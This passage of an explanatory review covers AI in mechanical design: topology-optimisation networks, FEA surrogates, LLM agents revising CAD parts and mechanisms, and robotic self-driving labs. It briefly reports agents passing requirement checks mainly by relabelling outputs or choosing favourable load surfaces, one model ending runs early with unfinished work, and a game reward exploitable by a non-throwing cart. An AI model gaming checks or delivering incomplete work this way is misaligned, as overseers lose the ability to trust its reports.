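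On fully random problems outside the training set, 39% of the designs failed, meaning that their compliance was more than double that of SIMP's designs. Running ten rounds of SIMP afterwards cut the failure rate to 16%. Generating 64 designs for each problem and keeping the best cut it to 11.5%, but this requires an FEA of each design. Some failed designs look almost identical to correct ones but miss a support or a load by a few cells. Larger and more varied training data has widened the range of problems that networks can be used on, but their designs still need checking.

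The main claimed advantage is speed, but the measured speedup depends on the classical program used for comparison, much as the verdict on Google's floorplanner depended on the version of annealing. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, re-ran the network from *Optimize Any Topology* on a 256 by 256 grid.

| Comparison | Network's speed advantage |
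|---|---|
| Times that the network's developers published | 134× |
| Both released programs on one workstation | 78.6× |
| Efficient SIMP program with the same 150 rounds | 18.6× |
| Efficient SIMP program, stopped once its design was as stiff and used no more material than allowed | 3.5× |

The last row favours SIMP in one respect, because Yang and Wang identified the stopping point only after the runs had finished. The row gives the median result for five problems, and on two of them SIMP never matched the network within 150 rounds. Yang and Wang later added a set of 25 problems. Across both sets and two rules for what counts as a match, the network's advantage ranged from 1.5× to 3.5×. On the five problems at 64 by 64 cells, the network was slower than SIMP on a graphics processor.

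The smaller advantage makes the training data much harder to pay for. SIMP's 150 rounds take 8.76 seconds, and at matching quality the network saves about 1.16 seconds per problem. If every training design took 8.76 seconds, the break-even number would be

2.2 million × 8.76 ÷ 1.16 ≈ 17 million problems

This figure is rough because the training designs vary in size, and it doesn't include training the network itself. A designer who wants many quick sketches might still prefer the network if someone else has already trained it.

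Yang and Wang also tested seven other methods. One, which uses a neural network to represent the design while optimising it, took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as SIMP to reach the same quality. Of the other six, two kept their advantage, one lost most of it, one was slower, and two had no fair comparison available. One of the two that kept their advantage is still about 16,000 times faster than the classical program in its own paper, but that program needs more than 4,600 FEA runs per design, and nobody has shown how the network compares with a better classical program.

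### Surrogates for the simulator

A surrogate like those that radio-chip designers use can replace the FEA and leave the search unchanged. Woldseth and colleagues describe one that learned stress patterns from 100,000 FEA runs on a beam whose supports never changed. Its test cases came from the same restricted set, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it would work on other parts.

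A surrogate can make large errors on shapes outside its training set. A round hole in a wide plate under tension roughly triples the stress at the hole's edge, so a surrogate trained only on plates without holes might predict 80 MPa where the true peak is 240 MPa. A search that reduces mass will tend to produce holes, which moves it towards shapes that the surrogate predicts poorly.

Here too, running the slow simulator on the best candidates catches such errors. Woldseth and colleagues describe a system that also adds the new results to the training set and retrains the surrogate before the next round of search. *eCNNTO* (2026) presents a network that speeds up classical topology optimisation instead of replacing it. In such methods, later SIMP rounds can correct some of the network's mistakes.

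Surrogates are most useful for small problems that come up repeatedly. To calculate the stiffness of a repeating pattern, such as a printed lattice, FEA needs only six load cases in three dimensions, and these are the same for every pattern. But the time saved depends on the solver used for comparison. Published times implied that one network for predicting how well a material conducts heat was 2,280 to 24,747 times faster than simulation. When Yang and Wang re-tested it, the network was 3.6 times faster than solving the same equations directly, which was also more accurate.

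### Agents that revise parts after a stress analysis

Language-model agents can use FEA as engineers do, to decide what to change in a design. Son and colleagues collected 50 design briefs from patents, supplier datasheets, engineering standards and student competitions. Twenty are for single parts and 30 are for assemblies. The agent writes CadQuery code, exports a STEP file and names the surfaces where the supports and loads act. A separate program meshes the design, runs the free FEA solver CalculiX and checks every requirement.

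Eight combinations of model and reasoning setting attempted all the briefs. None of the 400 first attempts met every requirement, and only one revised attempt did after a round of feedback. The best combination met about 19% of the requirements on its first attempts. That round of feedback raised the share of requirements met by 13 percentage points on average, and OpenAI's models gained far more from it than Anthropic's.

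GPT-5.5 on its second-highest reasoning setting went from meeting 16% of the requirements to meeting 38.8% after one round. In the longest run, with up to ten attempts and an average of 68 minutes per brief, it met 60.5% of the requirements overall and every requirement on nine briefs. That run also included a written plan, pictures of the part from 21 angles and, later, reports of how far the part had missed each requirement, so repetition was not the only cause of the improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so current agents might do better.

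The nine successes came from different kinds of change. In one, the agent replaced a steel column that was too slender with a braced box column, which is a real structural repair. Three other designs passed mainly because the agent corrected its labels, for instance by giving the part's mass under a name that the checker recognised. For a spacecraft panel, the agent kept the outline but replaced the solid material with a simplified model of a lightweight sandwich panel, which cut the mass from about 70 to 4.2 kg per square metre. Such a model probably wouldn't show whether the panel's skins could peel away from its core.

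The agent also has some control over its load case because it names the loaded surfaces. A force of 1,000 newtons produces a pressure of 10 MPa on 100 square millimetres but only 1 MPa on 1,000 square millimetres. One of the nine successes, a tool arm for a farm robot, passed after the agent gave it broad faces at both ends for the support and the load. That may be good design, since real brackets spread loads too, but the checker can't verify that the faces match the hardware that would bolt onto them.

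Earlier CAD systems were mostly scored on how closely their output resembled a reference model. For the GPT models, adding the written plan improved the match with reference shapes on two other benchmarks but raised the share of engineering requirements met by only 0.3 percentage points. Son and colleagues do not report building any of the designs.

### Throwing machines in a computer game

In the game *Besiege*, players build siege engines from standard blocks such as wheels, hinges and springs. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, used it to train a language model. The model lists the blocks and where each one attaches, and the game simulates the machine. The reward is

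validity × performance

where validity is 1 for a machine that satisfies the rules and 0 otherwise. For a car, performance is the distance it travels. For a throwing machine, it is the boulder's greatest height multiplied by the distance it covers.

Under that formula alone, a machine that doesn't throw could outscore one that does. A cart that carries the boulder 30 metres at a height of 1 metre would score 30, while a catapult that throws it 5 metres high and 5 metres far would score 25. The researchers therefore counted a throwing machine as valid only if the boulder rose above 3 metres. They also put a wall around the building area, because a tall enough cart could satisfy the height rule.

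The starting model was Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). It first learned to imitate 9,982 machines written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then went through 400 rounds of reinforcement learning. The table shows scores across 50 machines per task.

| Model | Throwing: valid | Throwing: mean | Throwing: best | Driving: valid | Driving: mean | Driving: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
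| Before training | 11 | 0.06 | 2.41 | 46 | 4.97 | 19.10 |
| Imitation only | 9 | 0.11 | 5.54 | 40 | 4.67 | 20.23 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 12 | 0.13 | 5.92 | 41 | 3.72 | 24.08 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 11 | 0.14 | 7.14 | 42 | 5.05 | 45.72 |

Training raised the best score on both tasks but hardly changed the mean. The fully trained model's 50 throwing machines scored about 7 points in total, and one machine accounted for nearly all of that. The best score is the more useful measure because a designer can simulate every candidate and keep the best, but one lucky machine can change it a lot.

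Training also made the machines more alike. In a run that skipped imitation, the average number of changes needed to turn one throwing machine into another fell from 10.9 after 40 rounds to 2.4 after 400. The average between catapults that human players had shared online was 15.7. The model mostly adjusted one kind of machine and rarely found a different mechanism. The machines exist only in a game that leaves out material properties, manufacturing tolerances and cost, so Zhang and colleagues warn that the results are not direct evidence of real engineering ability.

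### Mechanisms that have to work in sequence

A lock or an alarm clock needs its parts to push, catch and release one another in the right order. In a later study, *Can It Actually Work?*, the same group (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real CAD geometry on 46 tasks, from clamps and gearboxes to coin sorters. Their simulator calculates motion, contact and friction between rigid parts, so it can reveal a latch that fails to catch but not one that breaks.

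The requests leave the choice of mechanism open, which complicates testing. For example, a clock driven by a falling weight needs its weight raised, while a spring-driven clock needs winding. The researchers fixed what each machine must do, and a second agent worked out which handle to turn and what to measure on each design. The designing agent then received the failed functions with the measured values and revised its work within a three-hour limit. A separate final evaluation gave these numbers of successes out of 46.

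| Support for the designing agent | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and a simulator | 8 | 10 |
| Full system, but only pass or fail as feedback | 0 | 8 |
| Full system, without pictures of the design | 20 | 18 |
| Full system | 22 | 19 |

Both models gained a lot from organised tests. The effect of pictures is too small to distinguish from chance, since each model had one attempt per task. Astra's result of zero makes detailed feedback look more valuable than it is, because Astra ended some of those runs early and delivered unfinished work. Between them, four models using the full system solved 34 of the tasks.

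When agents chose their own tests, they left functions unchecked. Astra ran a clock's timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested its striker separately, but never tested setting the alarm, letting it ring and stopping it. In the finished clock, the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. Testing only one cycle can also miss a fault. A gripper designed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 picked up and released an object, but the object tipped over and the second grasp missed it. After Fable widened the pads and the support, the second grasp held with 14.4 newtons, above the required 10.

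The simulator can also represent a pair of gears as a fixed link between two rotating parts, without calculating how the teeth touch, so badly shaped teeth might pass. The program checks the original geometry for collisions only at selected positions, so it might miss collisions at others. GPT-6 Astra set up the final tests for every design, including its own, though the fixed requirements limit how much a misunderstanding could affect the results.

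Zhang and colleagues printed a few of the mechanisms in plastic and assembled them, including a two-digit counter, a gravity-driven timer and a machine that lifts a stack of cups to give access to the one at the back. Videos show them working, so at least some of the designs work as physical objects as well as in simulation. But the researchers chose which prototypes to show as qualitative examples, and they give no success rate for printed designs. They suggest using measurements of prototypes to correct the simulator's friction and contact settings, which would require physical tests on many more designs.

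## Mechanical design with automated physical testing

A few printed mechanisms can show that a simulated design works in plastic, but they can't guide a search through thousands of designs. Keith Brown's group at Boston University built a "self-driving lab" that can guide such a search. A robot prints small plastic structures, crushes them and records the energy they absorb, and a program uses the results to choose the next design.

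The group chose toughness, which is the energy a structure absorbs while something crushes it and equals the area under a graph of force against distance. A car's crumple zone, for example, must absorb a lot of energy without passing on a force that would hurt the passengers. Simulators predict toughness badly because finite element analysis (FEA) poorly models what happens once the plastic starts to give way, when its walls fold, crack and press against each other, and small printing flaws affect where it breaks.

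### A robot that prints and crushes

*A Bayesian experimental autonomous researcher for mechanical design* (Gongora, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version. Five 3D printers stand around a robot arm, which carries each finished part to a scale and then to a testing press. Every design is a "crossed barrel", two round plates with hollow columns between them. The designs differ only in the number, radius, wall thickness and twist angle of the columns.

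The group first printed 240 copies of one design and found that the standard deviation of their toughness was 12.8% of the mean. Testing two similar designs once each therefore often can't show which is tougher. The group then spread 600 designs evenly across the possible dimensions and crushed three copies of each, for 1,800 tests in all. Toughness ranged from 0.3 to 51.5 joules (J), with a mean of 15.3 J.

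A model fitted to these results predicted 43.4 J for the best design, but that design averaged only 35.4 J when measured (Gongora, Snapp and colleagues, 2021, *Using simulation to accelerate autonomous experimentation*). The highest of many uncertain predictions tends to be an overestimate, and in this laboratory a few more prints were enough to reveal the error.

### How Bayesian optimisation chooses the next test

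A grid search runs as many tests in poor regions as in good ones. Bayesian optimisation uses the results so far to decide where to test next. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review, describes the method's two parts as a probabilistic surrogate model and an acquisition function, which is a rule for ranking untested designs.

The Boston group's surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that designs with similar dimensions have similar toughness. The correlation between two designs falls as they become less alike:

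correlation = exp(−½ × (distance ÷ length scale)²)

The program estimates the length scale from the data. Suppose untested designs average 15 J with a standard deviation of 10 J, and one test gives 35 J. Leaving aside measurement noise, the prediction for another design is

15 + correlation × (35 − 15)

and its uncertainty is

10 × √(1 − correlation²)

For a design half a length scale away, the correlation is 0.88, so the prediction is about 33 J with an uncertainty of 5 J. For a design two length scales away, the correlation is 0.14, so the prediction is 18 J and the uncertainty is still 10 J, because the test provides almost no information about that design.

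The rule then has to weigh a good prediction against a large uncertainty. Expected improvement, the rule that worked best for the group, is the average amount by which a design would beat the best result so far, with any failure to beat it counted as zero. For a prediction m, an uncertainty s and a best result b,

expected improvement = (m − b) × Φ(z) + s × φ(z), with z = (m − b) ÷ s

Φ(z) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The table uses a best result of 30 J.

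| Design | Prediction (J) | Uncertainty (J) | Expected improvement (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 31 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 27 | 8 | 1.9 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 0.8 |

Expected improvement selects B, which will probably be worse than the current best but could be much better. Selecting by predicted performance alone would give A, and selecting by uncertainty alone would give C. The robot prints and crushes B, the program refits the model with the result, and the cycle repeats.

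Expected improvement can settle on a good region and miss a better one elsewhere. In one campaign, Gongora and colleagues therefore spent the first 12 hours testing the designs with the largest uncertainty and then switched to expected improvement.

### How large the saving is

The group ran six campaigns of 100 tests each and printed ten copies of each campaign's predicted best design. Five of the six designs were tougher than the best design from the grid search, including all three from campaigns that used expected improvement. In a further campaign with several printers working at once, the system matched the grid search's result after 32 tests, which took 12 hours, and beat it after 64.

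The paper's reported saving of almost 60-fold is 1,800 tests divided by 32. It comes from a single campaign, and the grid search tested three copies of every design. Counting designs instead of tests gives 600 ÷ 32, or about 19-fold. The group also notes that it ran more than 2,500 tests to show that 32 were enough.

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review from the same group, reports a median saving of 6-fold across 63 such comparisons from 42 studies. Most of the studies compared their method with random choice. A random search needs 69 tests for an even chance of finding a design in the top 1%, since 0.99^69 ≈ 0.5, so with a 6-fold saving a typical self-driving lab would need about 12. Most of the comparisons were also simulated campaigns on existing data, because a second physical campaign costs as much as the first.

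A language model can also choose the tests. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 control of a robot that mixes dyes to match a target colour. They described the task to the model only as numbers to adjust and numbers to match. The model reached its three targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimisation needed 21 and 34 for the first two and did not reach the third in 48 attempts. But Bayesian optimisation spent its first 12 attempts on random mixtures, more than the model needed in total for two of the targets, and each method had only one run per target. Unlike toughness, light absorption also follows simple curves, which the model could fit with a few lines of code.

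### Twenty-five thousand tests

Snapp, Verdier and colleagues (2024), in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership*, used an improved version of the robot to look for a structure with record energy-absorbing efficiency. They searched a family of twisted, lobed tubes described by 11 numbers and made from any of seven plastics. Even with only 12 values for each number, there are more than five trillion combinations of shape and plastic.

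The score was energy-absorbing efficiency, the energy a part absorbs as a percentage of what a perfect absorber of the same height would absorb. A perfect absorber would resist with the largest permitted force until it was crushed flat. If the limit is 1,000 newtons and the part is 20 mm tall, a perfect absorber would absorb 20 J, so a part that absorbs 15 J has an efficiency of 75%. The most efficient known material was balsa wood, at 71.8%.

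The robot made and crushed about 50 parts a day, 25,387 in total, of which 13,250 gave valid data. The program used the other 12,137 tests to learn which shapes the printers can't make and avoid them. Snapp and colleagues have published their data, whereas chip companies keep this kind of failure record private.

Boston University's *A Self-Driving Lab* dates the best single result, 75.2%, to January 2023. That result was 3.4 percentage points above balsa, but further copies of the same design averaged 73.1%. A different design averaged 73.3% over 15 copies, so the dependable gain over balsa is about 1.5 points.

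People rarely chose individual tests, but they changed the search several times. Snapp and colleagues highlight three of these changes.

| Test number | What the researchers changed | Best efficiency before | Best efficiency after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,829 | They had the program track each part's best efficiency and the load at which it occurred, not its efficiency at one fixed load | 45% | 55% |
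| 15,678 | They let hard plastic parts cool before the robot removed them, because removal had been bending them | 60% | 68% |
| 17,730 | They had the program predict only from tests close to the best design, because its model underrated the best parts | 70.6% | 75.2% |

No second robot ran without these changes, so some of the gains might have come anyway. Still, the program could not have diagnosed why parts were bent. Its only information was that parts were failing a height check, and a person had to work out that the removal step was the cause.

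Physical tests can also measure the wrong thing. The best parts are made of a hard plastic that stays flattened at about 23% of its original height, so they can take only one blow, and the score doesn't reflect this. A rubbery plastic recovered about 99% of its height within a minute, but its best design scored only 53% on average. The press also moves at 2 mm a minute, about 300,000 times slower than a collision at 10 metres a second. Snapp and colleagues cite earlier work in which their group predicted impact results from slow tests, but the record is for slow crushing.

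The performance of the winning shapes may also depend on the printers, which leave a scalloped surface that the digital model doesn't contain. The robot tested parts from five printers, which guards against dependence on a single device, a weakness of Thompson's evolved circuit. These tests don't show that the shapes would work as well if a factory moulded them.

### Correcting a simulator with a few measurements

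Snapp and colleagues did not use simulation because FEA could not calculate the later stages of crushing quickly or accurately. For other properties, a simulator can provide an initial estimate that a few tests then correct. For example, a simulator could predict the resilience of three designs (the energy each can store and still spring back), and the robot could then measure all three.

| Design | Simulated (J) | Measured (J) | Simulated × 0.80 (J) |
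|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| C | 2.00 | 1.57 | 1.60 |

The scale factor that fits the measurements best, by least squares, is

(1.00 × 0.80 + 1.50 × 1.23 + 2.00 × 1.57) ÷ (1.00² + 1.50² + 2.00²) = 5.785 ÷ 7.25 ≈ 0.80

If the simulator gives 2.50 J for a fourth design, the corrected figure is 2.0 J. An engineer who needs 2.2 J can reject that design without printing it. The engineer can't use rescaling to tell which design is best, though, because multiplying every prediction by 0.80 doesn't change their order.

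Gongora and colleagues used a more flexible correction in their 2021 study of the crossed barrels. A Gaussian process learned the difference between measurement and simulation, so the correction could vary between designs. Far from any tested design, the correction shrank to zero, leaving the simulator's prediction unchanged.

This worked well for resilience, which FEA predicted closely across 600 designs. After three tests, the best designs averaged 1.80 J in campaigns that started from the simulator and 1.05 J in campaigns that started without it. The two were about equal after 30 tests, so the group claims a 10-fold saving in tests. Compared with the 1,800-test grid search, the saving is 600-fold.

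The group also tested how simulator error affects the search by multiplying the simulator's predictions by a constant in simulated campaigns. Errors of about 10% made little difference. Larger errors slowed the search, and overestimates did more harm than underestimates. For example, if the simulator's predictions are 50% too high and the best tested design measures 1.8 J, an untested design with a true value of 1.4 J appears to offer 2.1 J. The program then wastes a test on it and may waste the next one too.

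### Where the correction fails

A correction works only if the simulator's errors follow a pattern that the tests reveal. If A, B and C all have thick walls, the factor of 0.80 cannot be relied on for a thin-walled design that buckles early. Testing thin-walled designs as well would fix that, but more tests would not help if the simulator's output is unrelated to the property that matters.

Suppose the same three designs have measured toughnesses of 30, 12 and 21 J. Least squares still gives a scaling factor of 12.4, which makes the predictions 12.4, 18.6 and 24.8 J. The toughest design then has the lowest prediction. In the real data, simulated resilience accounted for only 1.3% of the variation in toughness across the 600 designs, and using it as a starting guess saved no tests in simulated campaigns.

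The group then used FEA for something it could predict, the force at which a structure starts to give way. This let the program avoid the roughly 9% of possible designs that were too strong for the force limit. The program also divided each measured toughness by the predicted force. The resulting ratio varied more smoothly between designs, so it was easier to learn.

After 60 tests, three campaigns with this help had produced designs with median toughnesses of 50.7, 45.8 and 32.9 J, compared with 40.5, 35.9 and 33.6 J for three without it. The help probably made a difference, but one campaign that had it produced the lowest median of the six.

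### Pumps, cars, heat sinks and rocket engines

In other fields, researchers mostly search in simulation and build a few of the best designs at the end. Kubíčková, Gebouský and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating shape optimization by deep neural networks with on-the-fly determined architecture*, optimised an ejector, a pump with no moving parts that uses a fast jet to drag along a second fluid. They trained a neural network on 6,600 designs from an earlier simulated search, then searched with the network instead of the simulator. Finding and using the network took 152 processor-hours, and simulating about 500 of the resulting designs took 480. Continuing the search with the simulator alone took 6,912 processor-hours.

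They then printed and measured six pumps: two designs from the network's search, two from the simulator's, the original pump, and a control with the same lengths as one of the optimised pumps but ordinary walls. The control helps separate the effect of the new wall shape from that of the new lengths. They call the agreement between simulated and measured efficiency "not perfect" and attribute the mismatch to their simplified simulation, but the predicted trends held, and these matter more than exact values for choosing a shape.

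The evidence is weaker when the test doesn't measure the quantity the search improved. *Optimization and Generation in Aerodynamics Inverse Design* (2026) describes testing printed model cars in a miniature wind tunnel with a smoke generator. The main evidence is an image of each car averaged from 90 photographs, which shows the shape of the wake but doesn't measure drag.

Heat sinks, the metal parts that draw heat away from electronics, are cheap enough to machine in small numbers. *Experimental and Numerical Study on Various Liquid-Cooled Heat Sinks Including Topology Optimization* reports tests of eight aluminium ones, using a thermal camera and heaters in place of chips. Classical optimisation, not a learned model, produced the optimised channels. Many studies still stop before physical testing. *AlSi10Mg Heat Sinks for Passive Cooling*, for example, ranks several printable shapes by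 simulation, with the best running at 82°C, and leaves prototype tests to future work.

The Dubai company LEAP 71 generates rocket engine designs with Noyron, a program that encodes physics and engineering rules. 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that the company went from specification to firing two engines, each producing about 2 tons of thrust, in less than three weeks.

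Engineers can also use test firings to correct the simulator. When one of LEAP 71's copper engines stayed cooler than expected, at around 140°C, the company updated Noyron's thermal models, according to TCT Magazine. Testing one engine can reveal such an error but can't show whether the updated models hold for engines of other sizes.

### Why nobody crushes aircraft by the thousand

*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026) argues that in slow, valuable experiments, the physical test now sets the pace, not the AI system. Rocket engines are an example. The Exploration Company (2026) fired the first development model of its lunar lander engine 26 times in seven weeks, for a total of 375 seconds. In the same time, the Boston robot would crush about 2,450 parts at 50 a day, and each could have a different shape.

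The robot's testing speed depends on several conditions that an aircraft doesn't meet. Five printers make 50 parts a day, so each finishes a part about every two and a half hours. The press needs around ten minutes to flatten a 20 mm tall part, so a single press can serve all five printers. Each part uses a few grams of cheap plastic, a robot arm can lift it, and nobody is hurt when it breaks. The result of each test is a single number.

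An aircraft takes months to build and costs millions of dollars, and no single number describes how well it works. It has to survive gusts, hard landings, ice, heat and decades of repeated loading, and each of these needs its own test. Tests on a small printed model are only a partial substitute, because air flows differently around a small wing and plastic doesn't fail in the same way as aluminium.

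A wing manufacturer also has to meet a much higher standard of proof. The Boston group wanted a design that does well on average, and testing 15 copies is enough to estimate an average. But if one wing in 1,000 would break at its rated load, the manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 wings at that load to have a 95% chance of seeing one break.

Aircraft makers run most of their physical tests on small pieces. They break many samples of each material, then fewer joints and panels, and finally load one or two complete airframes. An automated laboratory could produce thousands of results for the material samples. For the whole aircraft, engineers still depend on simulators corrected with data from the smaller tests.
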